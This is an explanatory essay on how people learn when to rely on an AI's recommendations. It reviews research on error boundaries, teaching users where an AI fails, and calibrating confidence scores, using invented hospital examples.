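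An experiment could test the effect of the noise itself by paying about 7.5 cents for a right label instead of 4. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule would then earn 4 cents on average, even with two-sided errors. Accepting would be worthwhile whenever Marvin was more than 68% likely to be right, and outside the rule he is right 85% of the time. If players still didn't improve, a weak incentive would be a poor explanation. A weak incentive already doesn't explain well any failure to override inside the rule, where players lost 13 cents on average each time they accepted.

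The three one-sided conditions also differ in more than stochasticity. When all the errors fall inside the rule, a lower chance of error there means either Marvin makes fewer errors overall or more objects fit the rule.

### When a longer rule is better

One result seems to contradict the advice to prefer simple boundaries. With the number of features fixed and a single conjunction, scores *rose* as the rule gained literals. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors became more specific. Suppose that objects are spread evenly over features with two values each. Every extra literal then halves the number of objects that Marvin gets wrong:

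| Marvin errs on objects that are | Share of objects | Cents per object, accepting everything | Cents per object, knowing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| Red and square | 25% | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Red, square and small | 12.5% | +1.5 | 3.5 |

Under this assumption, even a player who learned nothing would earn more with the longer rule. The higher scores may therefore show only that an AI with fewer errors is more useful, not that longer rules are easier to learn.

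"Simpler is better" is thus reasonable advice only for AIs that make about the same number of errors. A system that fails on all young patients has a simpler error boundary than one that fails only on young patients with low blood pressure, but nobody would choose it for that reason, because it fails on more patients. An extra "or" in the boundary, however, gives the doctor a second group of patients to discover and remember.

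These results come from one game and small groups of players. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### How to choose between candidate systems

A hospital can't read a system's error boundary off a formula, but it can estimate one. A decision tree is a convenient tool for this. It sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the patient under 40?" and "Is his blood pressure low?" Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz used such trees in 2018 to help developers find faults in AI systems. For choosing a system, the procedure could be:

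1. Run every candidate on the same past cases with known outcomes, leaving out any that the developers used for training. Mark each recommendation right or wrong.
2. For each candidate, fit a tree that predicts "right" or "wrong" from features the doctors can see. Allow at most two or three questions in a row. Each endpoint where errors are common is a conjunction, and the answers leading to it are its literals.
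3. Apply the tree to a fresh set of cases. A tree can always find some pattern in the cases used to build it, and part of that pattern will be chance.
4. Count the errors that fall outside the groups the tree flags. These are the errors that a doctor couldn't anticipate even if she learned the tree by heart.
5. Estimate how accurate the doctors and each system would be together, using the doctors' own accuracy in the flagged groups.

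Here is an invented comparison using 1,000 fresh cases and doctors who are right about 85% of the patients in the flagged group:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 92% | 90% |
| Errors among the 100 patients its tree flags | 20 | 70 |
| Errors among the other 900 | 60 | 30 |
| Share of errors the tree leaves unexplained | 75% | 30% |
| Accuracy with doctors who override the flagged group | 92.5% | 95.5% |

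System A is more accurate, but system B gives better results with doctors who know its weak spot. If they don't know it and accept all the advice, A is better by 2 points. If doctors override the advice only for the flagged patients they recognise, the two systems do equally well when doctors recognise 40% of the flagged patients. The hospital therefore has to judge whether its doctors will learn to recognise at least that share.

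Despite the tie, system B is wrong about 70 of the 100 patients in a single group, and those patients bear most of the harm until the doctors learn the pattern. A hospital that chooses a system with concentrated errors needs to teach its doctors about them before the system goes into use.

A deeper tree usually explains more errors but is harder to remember. Bansal and colleagues suggest that users could cope with a more complex error boundary if a scratchpad recorded and summarised the errors seen so far. They also recommend removing features that neither the AI nor the person needs. When a feature makes the AI more accurate, developers should weigh that gain against how much harder it makes the AI's errors to learn.

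*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns against choosing a model on predictability alone, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. One remedy is to plot each candidate's accuracy against its predictability and discard any that another candidate beats on both. The paper also warns that keeping a model simple may make its recommendations predictable but not its errors.

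### Training an AI for the pair

Developers can also try to design the AI from the start to work better with people. They usually train a classifier with log-loss, a penalty that grows as the AI assigns less probability to the correct answer. Log-loss treats every case the same way, whether or not a person would rely on the answer.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues instead trained classifiers to maximise the expected utility of the person and AI together. They assumed the rule given earlier, under which the person accepts the AI's answer when its stated confidence reaches *a* − λ/(1 + β) and otherwise solves the case herself. Here *a* is her accuracy, λ her effort and β the penalty for a mistake. If the AI assigns probability *P* to the correct answer, an accepted case has an expected utility of (1 + β)*P* − β.

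When a person solves a case themselves, its utility doesn't depend on *P*. The size of the AI's error doesn't matter for cases below the threshold, so developers can give up accuracy on those cases to make the AI more reliable on the ones people accept.

Suppose the person is always right, her effort costs 0.5 and a mistake costs 1. The threshold is then 75% and solving a case is worth 0.5. Here are two invented AIs whose stated confidence matches their accuracy in each group:

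| | Cases it gets right 95% of the time | Remaining cases | Overall accuracy | Utility per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 40% | 60%, right 70% of the time | 80% | 0.66 |
| Second AI | 60% | 40%, right 50% of the time | 77% | 0.74 |

An accepted case is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average, so the first AI yields 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The second AI is less accurate, but it saves the person from solving a fifth of the cases.

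On real data the gains were much less convincing. Bansal and colleagues used records on credit, criminal reoffending and deaths in hospital, and measured utility in two ways. Expected utility uses the AI's probabilities, as in the formula. Empirical utility counts the rewards and penalties that the decisions would actually have brought. For the simpler type of classifier they tried, with the same settings as in the example, retraining changed the results as follows:

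| Data | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| Hospital deaths (MIMIC) | 88.1% | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |

Expected utility rose on three of the four datasets, while empirical utility fell on all of them. It also fell on all four with a small neural network.

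Under this formula, an AI can improve its score without improving any decisions. If the AI recommends the correct answer with 80% confidence, the case scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. At 99% confidence, it scores 0.98. The person accepts the same correct answer both times and gets the same reward of 1. Bansal and colleagues defend expected utility as the proper guide to decisions under uncertainty, but add that it requires well-calibrated probabilities.

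On the FICO data, even whether the AI is useful depends on the measure. The original classifier had an expected utility of 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 that the person would achieve alone, so retraining made the AI unsure about everything, which left every case to the person. But the original's empirical utility was 0.575, so by that measure retraining removed useful advice.

This training method may have missed better partners. Bansal and colleagues reduced the real datasets to two features each and searched exhaustively for the classifier with the highest empirical utility. It beat the most accurate classifier on two of the four datasets, but only by 0.005 and 0.007. On synthetic data built to match their argument, the gain was 0.068. Their claim that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate is therefore mathematically sound, but these experiments, which also had no human participants,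 give little reason to expect a large benefit in practice.

### When people trust an AI that agrees with them

The simulated person in that work responds only to the AI's confidence. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assumed a person who follows her own judgement when she is confident and otherwise accepts the AI's advice with probability *r*. They set *r* to the rate at which the AI agrees with her when she is confident. This is based on Lu and Yin's finding that people use agreement as a substitute for outcomes.

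An AI can then lose influence by correctly contradicting her confident judgements. Suppose that, on the cases where she is unsure, the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 50% of the time. If it agrees with 90% of her confident judgements, the pair gets 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77% of the unsure cases right. If it contradicts her more often and *r* falls to 60%, the pair gets 68% of them right, even if all the contradictions were correct.

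Amin and colleagues tested several AIs on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the people's decisions using real annotations and confidence ratings:

| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for the pair | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialised models combined | 82.6% | 75.1% |

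The simulated people alone were right 65.1% of the time. The second AI is 4.9 points less accurate than the standard one but makes the pair 1.8 points more accurate, which supports the general idea. The third AI combines two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be right where they aren't. It shows the answer of whichever model is more confident.

The combination's result looks the most impressive, but the combination is also far more accurate on its own than the standard AI. A person who accepted all its answers would do better than the simulated pair, so the comparison doesn't show that anything besides accuracy makes it a good teammate. The simulated people also had no mental model of which photographs it gets wrong. A real user might find its errors harder to learn, because two models with different weaknesses would take turns answering through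 one interface.

### Do language models have learnable error boundaries?

All these methods assume that an AI's errors form groups that a person could describe. But Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* describes language models' errors as seemingly random and not clustered around particular topics. If that were true of a model, no tree would explain much of its error.

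Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found such groups. They measured each group's coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least a third of the model's answers in the group were wrong.

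One of their datasets has 4,900 maths problems, sorted by 49 American school standards. GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups that met the criterion, and together they contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors. A user who learned that group perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%.

Other ways of grouping the problems might explain more. The groups came from labels people had already given the questions, and a model's weak spots need not follow a school curriculum. Stringham and colleagues excluded one standard with 0% accuracy because such an outlier would have skewed the analysis. If those failures were real and not caused by faulty questions, that standard would have been the easiest for users to learn.

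Groups that contain most of a model's errors can be unhelpful too. Every maths subject in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, met the criterion for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the groups contained all its errors on the maths questions. The resulting rule is not to rely on the model for maths, which may be good advice but doesn't help people decide which maths answers to accept. These are old models, and newer ones make far fewer errors on school maths. The results show that describable groups can exist, but not how much of a current model's error they would explain.

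The cut-off of 0.5 is also a choice, and a better one can be calculated from the payoffs. If a user should accept only answers that are more than 80% likely to be right, as in the assembly-line game, she should override any group with an error ratio above 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. More groups would exceed this lower cut-off.

*PredictaBoard* (2025) compares language models by pairing each with an assessor, a separate program that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly before the model has seen it. Ranking the pairs favors models that are often right and whose successes are predictable. A good score shows that a model's errors follow some pattern, but the assessor may rely on patterns that no person could notice or remember. A shallow decision tree is still needed to find out whether a user could learn the pattern.

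A general-purpose chatbot is the hardest case for such a tree, because users can ask it anything, so there is no fixed list of features to split on. A narrower task makes this easier. For example, a hospital that uses a language model only to pick out a patient's current medicines from referral letters can record each letter's length, whether it is typed or handwritten, and how many medicines it lists. The hospital can then check a few hundred answers and compare models as it would compare readmission systems.

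## Teach users where the AI fails

If the hospital already knows that the readmission system fails on young patients with low blood pressure, someone can teach the doctor this before she starts, so she doesn't need eight months of outcomes to find out. The general procedure is to find groups of cases where the AI does unusually well or badly, describe them in words users understand, show examples, and let users practise with correction.

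Teaching users where the system fails can help until developers repair it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) argue in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that repairs can need training data that is slow and expensive to collect, and that fixing one fault often causes another. But teaching also takes time, and people can remember only so much, so the hospital has to decide what to teach first.

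### Choose which groups to teach first

A lesson is worth most when the group is large, the AI and the person differ a lot in accuracy, and users currently make the wrong choice. Suppose the hospital has found three groups that don't overlap (the figures are invented):

| Patients | Number per 1,000 | Doctors right, unaided | System right | Advice doctors now accept | Lesson | Extra right decisions per 1,000 patients |
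|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low blood pressure | 50 | 85% | 40% | 90% | Override | 50 × 0.90 × 0.45 = 20 |
| Old, many illnesses | 200 | 60% | 93% | 85% | Accept | 200 × 0.15 × 0.33 = 10 |
| Transferred from another hospital | 40 | 80% | 30% | 10% | Override | 40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2 |

The last column is the number of patients multiplied by the share of decisions the lesson would change and by the difference in accuracy. This calculation leaves out effort and assumes all mistakes are equally harmful.

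The system performs worst with transferred patients, but the lesson about them comes last because the doctors already override nearly all of its advice on those patients. The lesson on old patients, which covers a strength of the system, is worth five times as much.

These gains assume that every doctor learns the lesson and applies it only to the right patients. Suppose another 300 patients per 1,000 are young with normal blood pressure, and that the system is right on 97% of them and doctors on 90%, as in the earlier survey. If the doctors conclude that the system is bad with young people and stop accepting its advice on this group as well, they lose 300 × 0.07 = 21 right decisions, which cancels the whole benefit of the first lesson.

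### Tell users how the AI does on a named group

The simplest way to teach users where an AI fails is to tell them in a sentence. Cabrera and colleagues call a statement of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases a "behaviour description". For example, a description might state how often a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails. Developers find the subgroups with their ordinary debugging tools and write the descriptions themselves, without a special algorithm. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that a description tell the user whether and how to override the AI, be short enough to remember, and concern a failure that is common or serious.

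They tested the idea on 225 crowd workers with three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, they randomly assigned 25 people to work alone, 25 to work with an AI, and 25 to work with the AI and descriptions. The AI was a mock-up, so they could fix its accuracy on each participant's 30 cases:

| Cases | AI right | Fake reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
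|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | Any | Any | Any |
| 5 | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The AI was therefore right 73% of the time, although participants were told 90%. Each description appeared on the screen beside the cases it applied to. Participants didn't have to remember it or recognise the group, so their task was easier than the one the doctor would face a month after a training session.

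People with the AI and descriptions did better than people working alone on the reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and on the birds (0 to 16 points). But they did not do significantly better overall on either task than people who had the AI without descriptions, so the gains could come largely from having an AI. On the birds, people with descriptions were more accurate on average than either people or the AI alone, but on the reviews they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. There was no overall effect on the satellite images. People labelled about 90% of them correctly without help and could correct the AI's mistakes without a warning.

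The woodpecker results are the best evidence for descriptions. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but many followed the AI when it mislabelled them. People who saw the warning did significantly better on these birds than those who saw only the AI's answer.

On the reviews, the warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy in either group, though they could have. A review is either truthful or deceptive, so when an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do with the warning. If they relied on their own judgement instead, it was a poor substitute, since people working alone were right only 56% of the time. Telling participants to choose the opposite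 answer would have been more useful than giving them an accuracy figure.

Cabrera and colleagues also noticed that people who saw descriptions of the weak groups seemed to rely on the AI more on the 20 ordinary cases, which the researchers hadn't predicted. One possible reason is that knowing where an AI fails makes it look more dependable everywhere else. This contributed to the higher overall scores, but the difference from people who had the AI without descriptions wasn't significant, so it needs a larger test.

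### Choose examples that change decisions

Describing where an AI fails requires someone to name the group of cases involved. The alternative is to show users well-chosen examples and let them work out the group. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) choose the examples by simulating how a learner would use them.

The simulated learner starts with a habit, such as leaving a case to the AI whenever her own chance of error is above some level. Each teaching example then adds a memory of a case, the better choice for it (use the AI or decide alone) and a radius. When a new case is similar enough to fall within the radius, she makes the same choice. If it falls within several radii, she takes a weighted vote of those examples' choices, in which more similar examples count more. If it falls within none, she follows her habit.

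The selection works like this:

1. Start with no examples and calculate the simulated learner's loss, for instance how many cases she gets wrong.
2. Try adding each available case, with each possible radius, and recalculate the loss.
3. Keep the case and radius that reduce it most. A strict version allows a radius only if every case inside it calls for the same choice.
4. Repeat until there are as many examples as the lesson has room for.

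Choosing examples one at a time may miss the best combination. But Mozannar and colleagues prove that, under the strict version, the chosen examples achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best set of the same size. For example, if a learner makes 30 errors without teaching and the best nine examples would cut that to 10, the nine chosen examples would leave at most about 17.

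The proof applies to the simulated learner, and even she can do much worse if the program makes wrong assumptions about her. In one simulation with 30 examples, her accuracy was 6 points below the best achievable when the program knew everything about her. The gap was 13 points when the program didn't know which cases she gets wrong on her own, but only 7 when it didn't know her initial habit. A hospital that wants to choose examples this way should therefore start by measuring how accurate its doctors are without the AI.

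A real learner works through each example as an exercise. She answers the question, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have relied on the AI. Next she sees two contrasting cases that mark the edge of the region, along with ten words typical of it. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this with 150 crowd workers, whom they randomly divided into three groups of 50. The task was to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group worked through nine examples chosen by the algorithm. Another learned from examples chosen with LIME, a method that highlights the words that most influenced a model's answer. The third had no teaching. Everyone then answered 15 test questions, scored from 0 to 100 by how far the words of their answers overlapped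 with the correct ones:

| | Algorithm's examples | LIME examples | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Teaching brought no overall gain, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage, because only untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Teaching did seem to help people recognise which questions they should answer themselves, but it didn't help them recognise which to leave to the AI.

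The rules that participants wrote are more informative than the scores. A correct rule identified a topic that the AI was good or bad at. Of the 50 people who saw the algorithm's examples, 25 worked out the right rules, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group. Among the other 25 who saw the algorithm's examples, 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of the topic, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. One rule that was too broad was that the AI is good at "people", when the real group was musicians.

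People who wrote correct rules averaged 62.8 on the test, and those who didn't averaged 53.5. The gap may not be due to the teaching, because people weren't randomly assigned to write correct rules, and careful workers may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Even people who wrote correct rules didn't always follow them. They averaged 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, although their notes were on the screen and the AI's errors were entirely predictable from the topic.

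### Find the rules that users get wrong

Half the participants missed the rule, so the next step was to state it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntegrAI, a program that finds groups of similar cases where people currently misjudge whether to rely on the AI and has a language model describe each group.

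The program needs a set of cases with known answers, the AI's answer to each, the answers people give alone, and a record of whether people use the AI's answer when they have it. It converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. It then looks for a region, defined by a centre, a radius and a weight for each dimension, and attaches one instruction to it, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". The value of a region is

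gain = sum over its cases of (loss under people's present habit − loss under the instruction)

This applies the calculation from the three groups of patients to each case. The program favours regions that are neither tiny nor huge and where the same choice is right for most cases. After adding the best region, it recalculates the gains and searches for the next one. It keeps only regions whose gain is above a minimum.

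At this point a region is only a set of numbers. To put it into words, the program gives a language model short texts describing 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and prompts it for a description that separates the two groups. The program then looks for two counterexamples, the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists and prompts the model again.

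One region consisted of night-time photographs of highways without cars. The first description covered the highway, the night and the weather but missed the empty road, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After a busy city street at night was added as a counterexample, the next round's description included "uncongested". Examples from outside the region matter because, without them, the model described a set of pictures of apples as "fruit".

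In each lesson, the user judges a case from the region and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the region, the instruction, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of further examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with 50 people in each group. In one, participants judged whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the instruction and description on the screen whenever a test case fell into one of the regions (labeled "reminders" in the table).

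| Percentage correct | Traffic lights | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, lessons and reminders | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| People with AI, reminders only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI, regions from another method, no descriptions | 80.4 | not tested |

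The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.042). People who had the lessons also took about 6 seconds per photograph instead of 8. The comparison was fairly demanding, because people without lessons had already read a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph.

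The evidence that the program's search and descriptions caused the gain is weaker. People who practised on regions from another method, without descriptions, scored 80.4%, which isn't significantly above 77.2%. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the lessons without descriptions might be nearly as good.

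The reminders brought no clear benefit on either task. On the knowledge questions, people who saw only reminders took 6 seconds longer per question than people who had the AI without reminders. They also scored 5 points lower, though that difference wasn't significant after correction.

### Teaching people about language models

The lessons had no effect on the knowledge questions, where there may have been little for them to improve. GPT-3.5 was right 20 percentage points more often than people working alone, so overriding it would rarely have helped. Each answer also came with a one-sentence explanation, and some of these included an explicit warning that the question couldn't be answered from the information given, which participants who hadn't had the lessons could also read. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but overriding a better model would help even less often, unless its users are experts.

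Stringham and colleagues, who found the groups of maths errors described earlier, also investigated why such teaching has had disappointing results, and concluded that automatic methods need to get better at finding these groups. In their own user study, teaching helped people anticipate when a language model was likely to be wrong, but the study didn't show a gain in the accuracy of people and AI together. As with the crowd workers who ignored their own notes, people can know where an AI fails without making better decisions.

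Many introductions to AI explain how the system works instead of where it fails. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested such an explanation on 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants. Half, chosen at random, watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also covered how the assistant's language model produces suggestions and how the program filters them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The experimenters had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

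People who saw the longer video answered more questions about the mechanism correctly. But their letters contained more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly (*d* = 0.67, or about two thirds of a standard deviation). They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. The longer-video group did find it somewhat easier to use, but the difference was not significant after statistical correction. They also suggest that this group may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their spelling. In interviews, most participants in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes.

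With 24 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for *d* runs from 0.1 to 1.25, or from almost nothing to a huge difference. Several other details call for caution:

- Rismani and colleagues had predicted *fewer* errors after the longer video and used a one-sided test, which isn't suited to confirming the opposite. A two-sided test on the same figures gives *p* ≈ 0.025, so the difference is still significant.
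- In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one.
- Only 10 of the 24 people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the other 24. Native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but a sample this small could easily miss one.
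- The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, with no correction for multiple tests.

The study is a good reason not to assume that explaining how an AI assistant works will help people catch its errors, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation makes them miss more. The videos explained how the assistant works but didn't cover where its suggestions go wrong, so we can conclude little from the study about whether a warning would have helped. The language model was an old one, but this hardly matters because the experimenters planted the mistakes themselves.

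### When the lesson itself is wrong

A lesson can be accurate for a group on average but wrong for subgroups within it. Suppose the 50 young patients with low blood pressure are 30 men and 20 women, and the system is right about 1 of the men and 19 of the women. "Right 40% of the time" is then correct for the group, but far too high for the men and far too low for the women. Doctors who follow the lesson will override good advice about the women, and a doctor who notices this may stop believing the lesson about the men as well. Before teaching a description, the hospital should have a colleague use its exact wording to pick out matching cases from a new set, then check the system's accuracy on those cases and on obvious subgroups.

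This check also shows whether people can recognise the group. According to the card in the traffic-light experiment, the AI was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. Users would already need the answer to know which figure applied. In other cases the necessary information exists, but users don't see it in time. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people decided whether to land a probe on Mars with the help of an AI. In one of the two experiments, the AI failed under a condition they weren't told about. People were better at telling where the AI went wrong when they saw information about the surroundings, such as dust storms near the landing site, before it gave its view.

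If users learn rules that are too broad, like the one about "people" instead of musicians, they should see contrasting examples. For the readmission system, a lesson might show a doctor a wrong prediction for a 30-year-old with low blood pressure, then correct predictions for a 30-year-old with normal blood pressure and a 75-year-old with low blood pressure. The doctor should say what she would do with each prediction before seeing the result. If she overrides all three, she has learned only to distrust the system.

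More rules aren't always better either. The experiments here taught between two and ten regions, but none compared a short list with a long one, so the best number is unknown. The earlier table can still help decide where to stop. The lesson on transferred patients adds 2 right decisions per 1,000, and the lesson on young patients adds 20. If learning the first makes doctors 10 percentage points less likely to remember the second, they lose as many right decisions as they gain.

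The hardest failures to teach are those nobody has found. Mozannar and colleagues tested how much their program, IntegrAI, misses by simulating people and AIs with known strong and weak regions in three datasets and having the program search for those regions. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17, and three other methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11. A search can therefore find regions that are useful for teaching and still give a poor picture of where the AI fails.

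If people who see a list of the AI's weak spots then rely on it more everywhere else, undiscovered failures become more dangerous. The participants who saw behaviour descriptions may have done this. The lesson should tell doctors that the list is incomplete, and the hospital should keep telling them what happened to patients outside the listed groups.

Most of this evidence comes from crowd workers with no particular expertise. Doctors may spot a bad recommendation without any warning, or they may trust their own judgement too much to act on a warning. Cai and colleagues, cited in the exemplar paper by Mozannar and colleagues, used research with 21 pathologists to draw up guidelines on what clinicians want to know about an AI before working with it. The guidelines can help a hospital decide what to put in a lesson, but they don't show whether the lesson will improve decisions. If the hospital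 can't train all its doctors at once, it can test this by training a randomly chosen group first and comparing their decisions with those of the doctors still waiting.

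## Show how likely the AI is to be wrong in each case

A lesson about the AI's errors with young patients who have low blood pressure helps only if the doctor remembers it months later and recognizes such a patient. If the screen shows a signal such as "90% sure" beside each recommendation, she has less to remember. She still has to learn what "90% sure" means when this particular system displays it.

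### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that its own answer is right. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% are right. Suppose the doctor should accept only recommendations that are more than 80% likely to be right, as in the assembly-line game, and that a count of past cases gives these invented figures:

| Stated confidence | Actually right | Choice if she believes the score | Best choice |
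|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | Accept | Accept |
| 90% | 70% | Accept | Override |
| 75% | 60% | Override | Override |

A doctor who believes the scores accepts the recommendations in the middle group and, at the game's payoffs, loses an average of 2 cents on each. A doctor who has learned what the scores mean overrides those recommendations, even though most of them are right. The scores are still useful to her because they rank the recommendations correctly. She only has to raise her cut-off for accepting them from 80% to somewhere between 90% and 99%.

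She can't tell from one or two errors whether the score is accurate. Among 20 recommendations marked 90%, she should expect two errors if the score is accurate and six if the true figure is 70%. If she stops believing the score at the fourth error, she has a 13% chance of rejecting it when it is accurate and an 11% chance of still believing it when the true figure is 70%.

If a hospital finds that its system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it can display 70% instead, so that staff don't have to work this out themselves. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, corrected a neural network's scores in this way using isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the share of past answers with similar scores that were right, while keeping the scores in the same order.

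A corrected score, like a lesson about a group of patients, can be accurate on average but wrong for some of them. Suppose 200 patients get a score of 90% and the system is right for 180 of them, which matches the score. If 20 of the 200 are young with low blood pressure, the system could be right for only 8 of those 20 and for 172 of the other 180. Unless the developers have checked the scores within such groups, the doctor needs the lesson as well as the score.

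### Learning to correct a biased score

If nobody corrects an AI's confidence scores, users may learn to do it themselves. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer for which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time.

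Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. In the standard version, answers above 50% confidence were usually right and those below it were usually wrong. The overconfident version showed higher confidence scores, which raised the best cut-off for trusting an answer to about 75%, and the underconfident version showed lower scores, which reduced it to about 25%. In the reversed version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

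| Version of the AI | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard scores. Those with the overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be correct, but only 19% by the end. The reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of participants in that group were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

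To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how a participant turns the AI's stated confidence *c* into her own belief *v* that the AI is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Both logarithms are log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The number *b* is her baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is her sensitivity to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value, and someone with a negative *w* treats a high score as a warning.

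After each trial, the participant compares her belief with the result *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, δ = *g* − *v*, changes both numbers:

- new *b* = *b* + α<sub>b</sub> × δ
- new *w* = *w* + α<sub>w</sub> × δ × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe conditioning. The learning rates α determine how much one surprise changes her expectation, and they can differ between right and wrong answers.

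The average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so she put the chance that an answer was right at 89% if the AI marked it 90%, and at 65% if the AI marked it 50%. Suppose the overconfident AI then marks an answer 90% and is wrong. At the average learning rates after an error for participants with that AI (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*), her *b* falls to 0.19 and her *w* to 0.59. This lowers her trust at nearly every score, to 82% for an answer marked 90% and 55% for one marked 50%.

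By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. With the reversed AI, the people who learned ended with a *w* of about −2.2. Those who didn't ended near zero, which means they had come to ignore the scores but never learned to interpret them in reverse. The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements.

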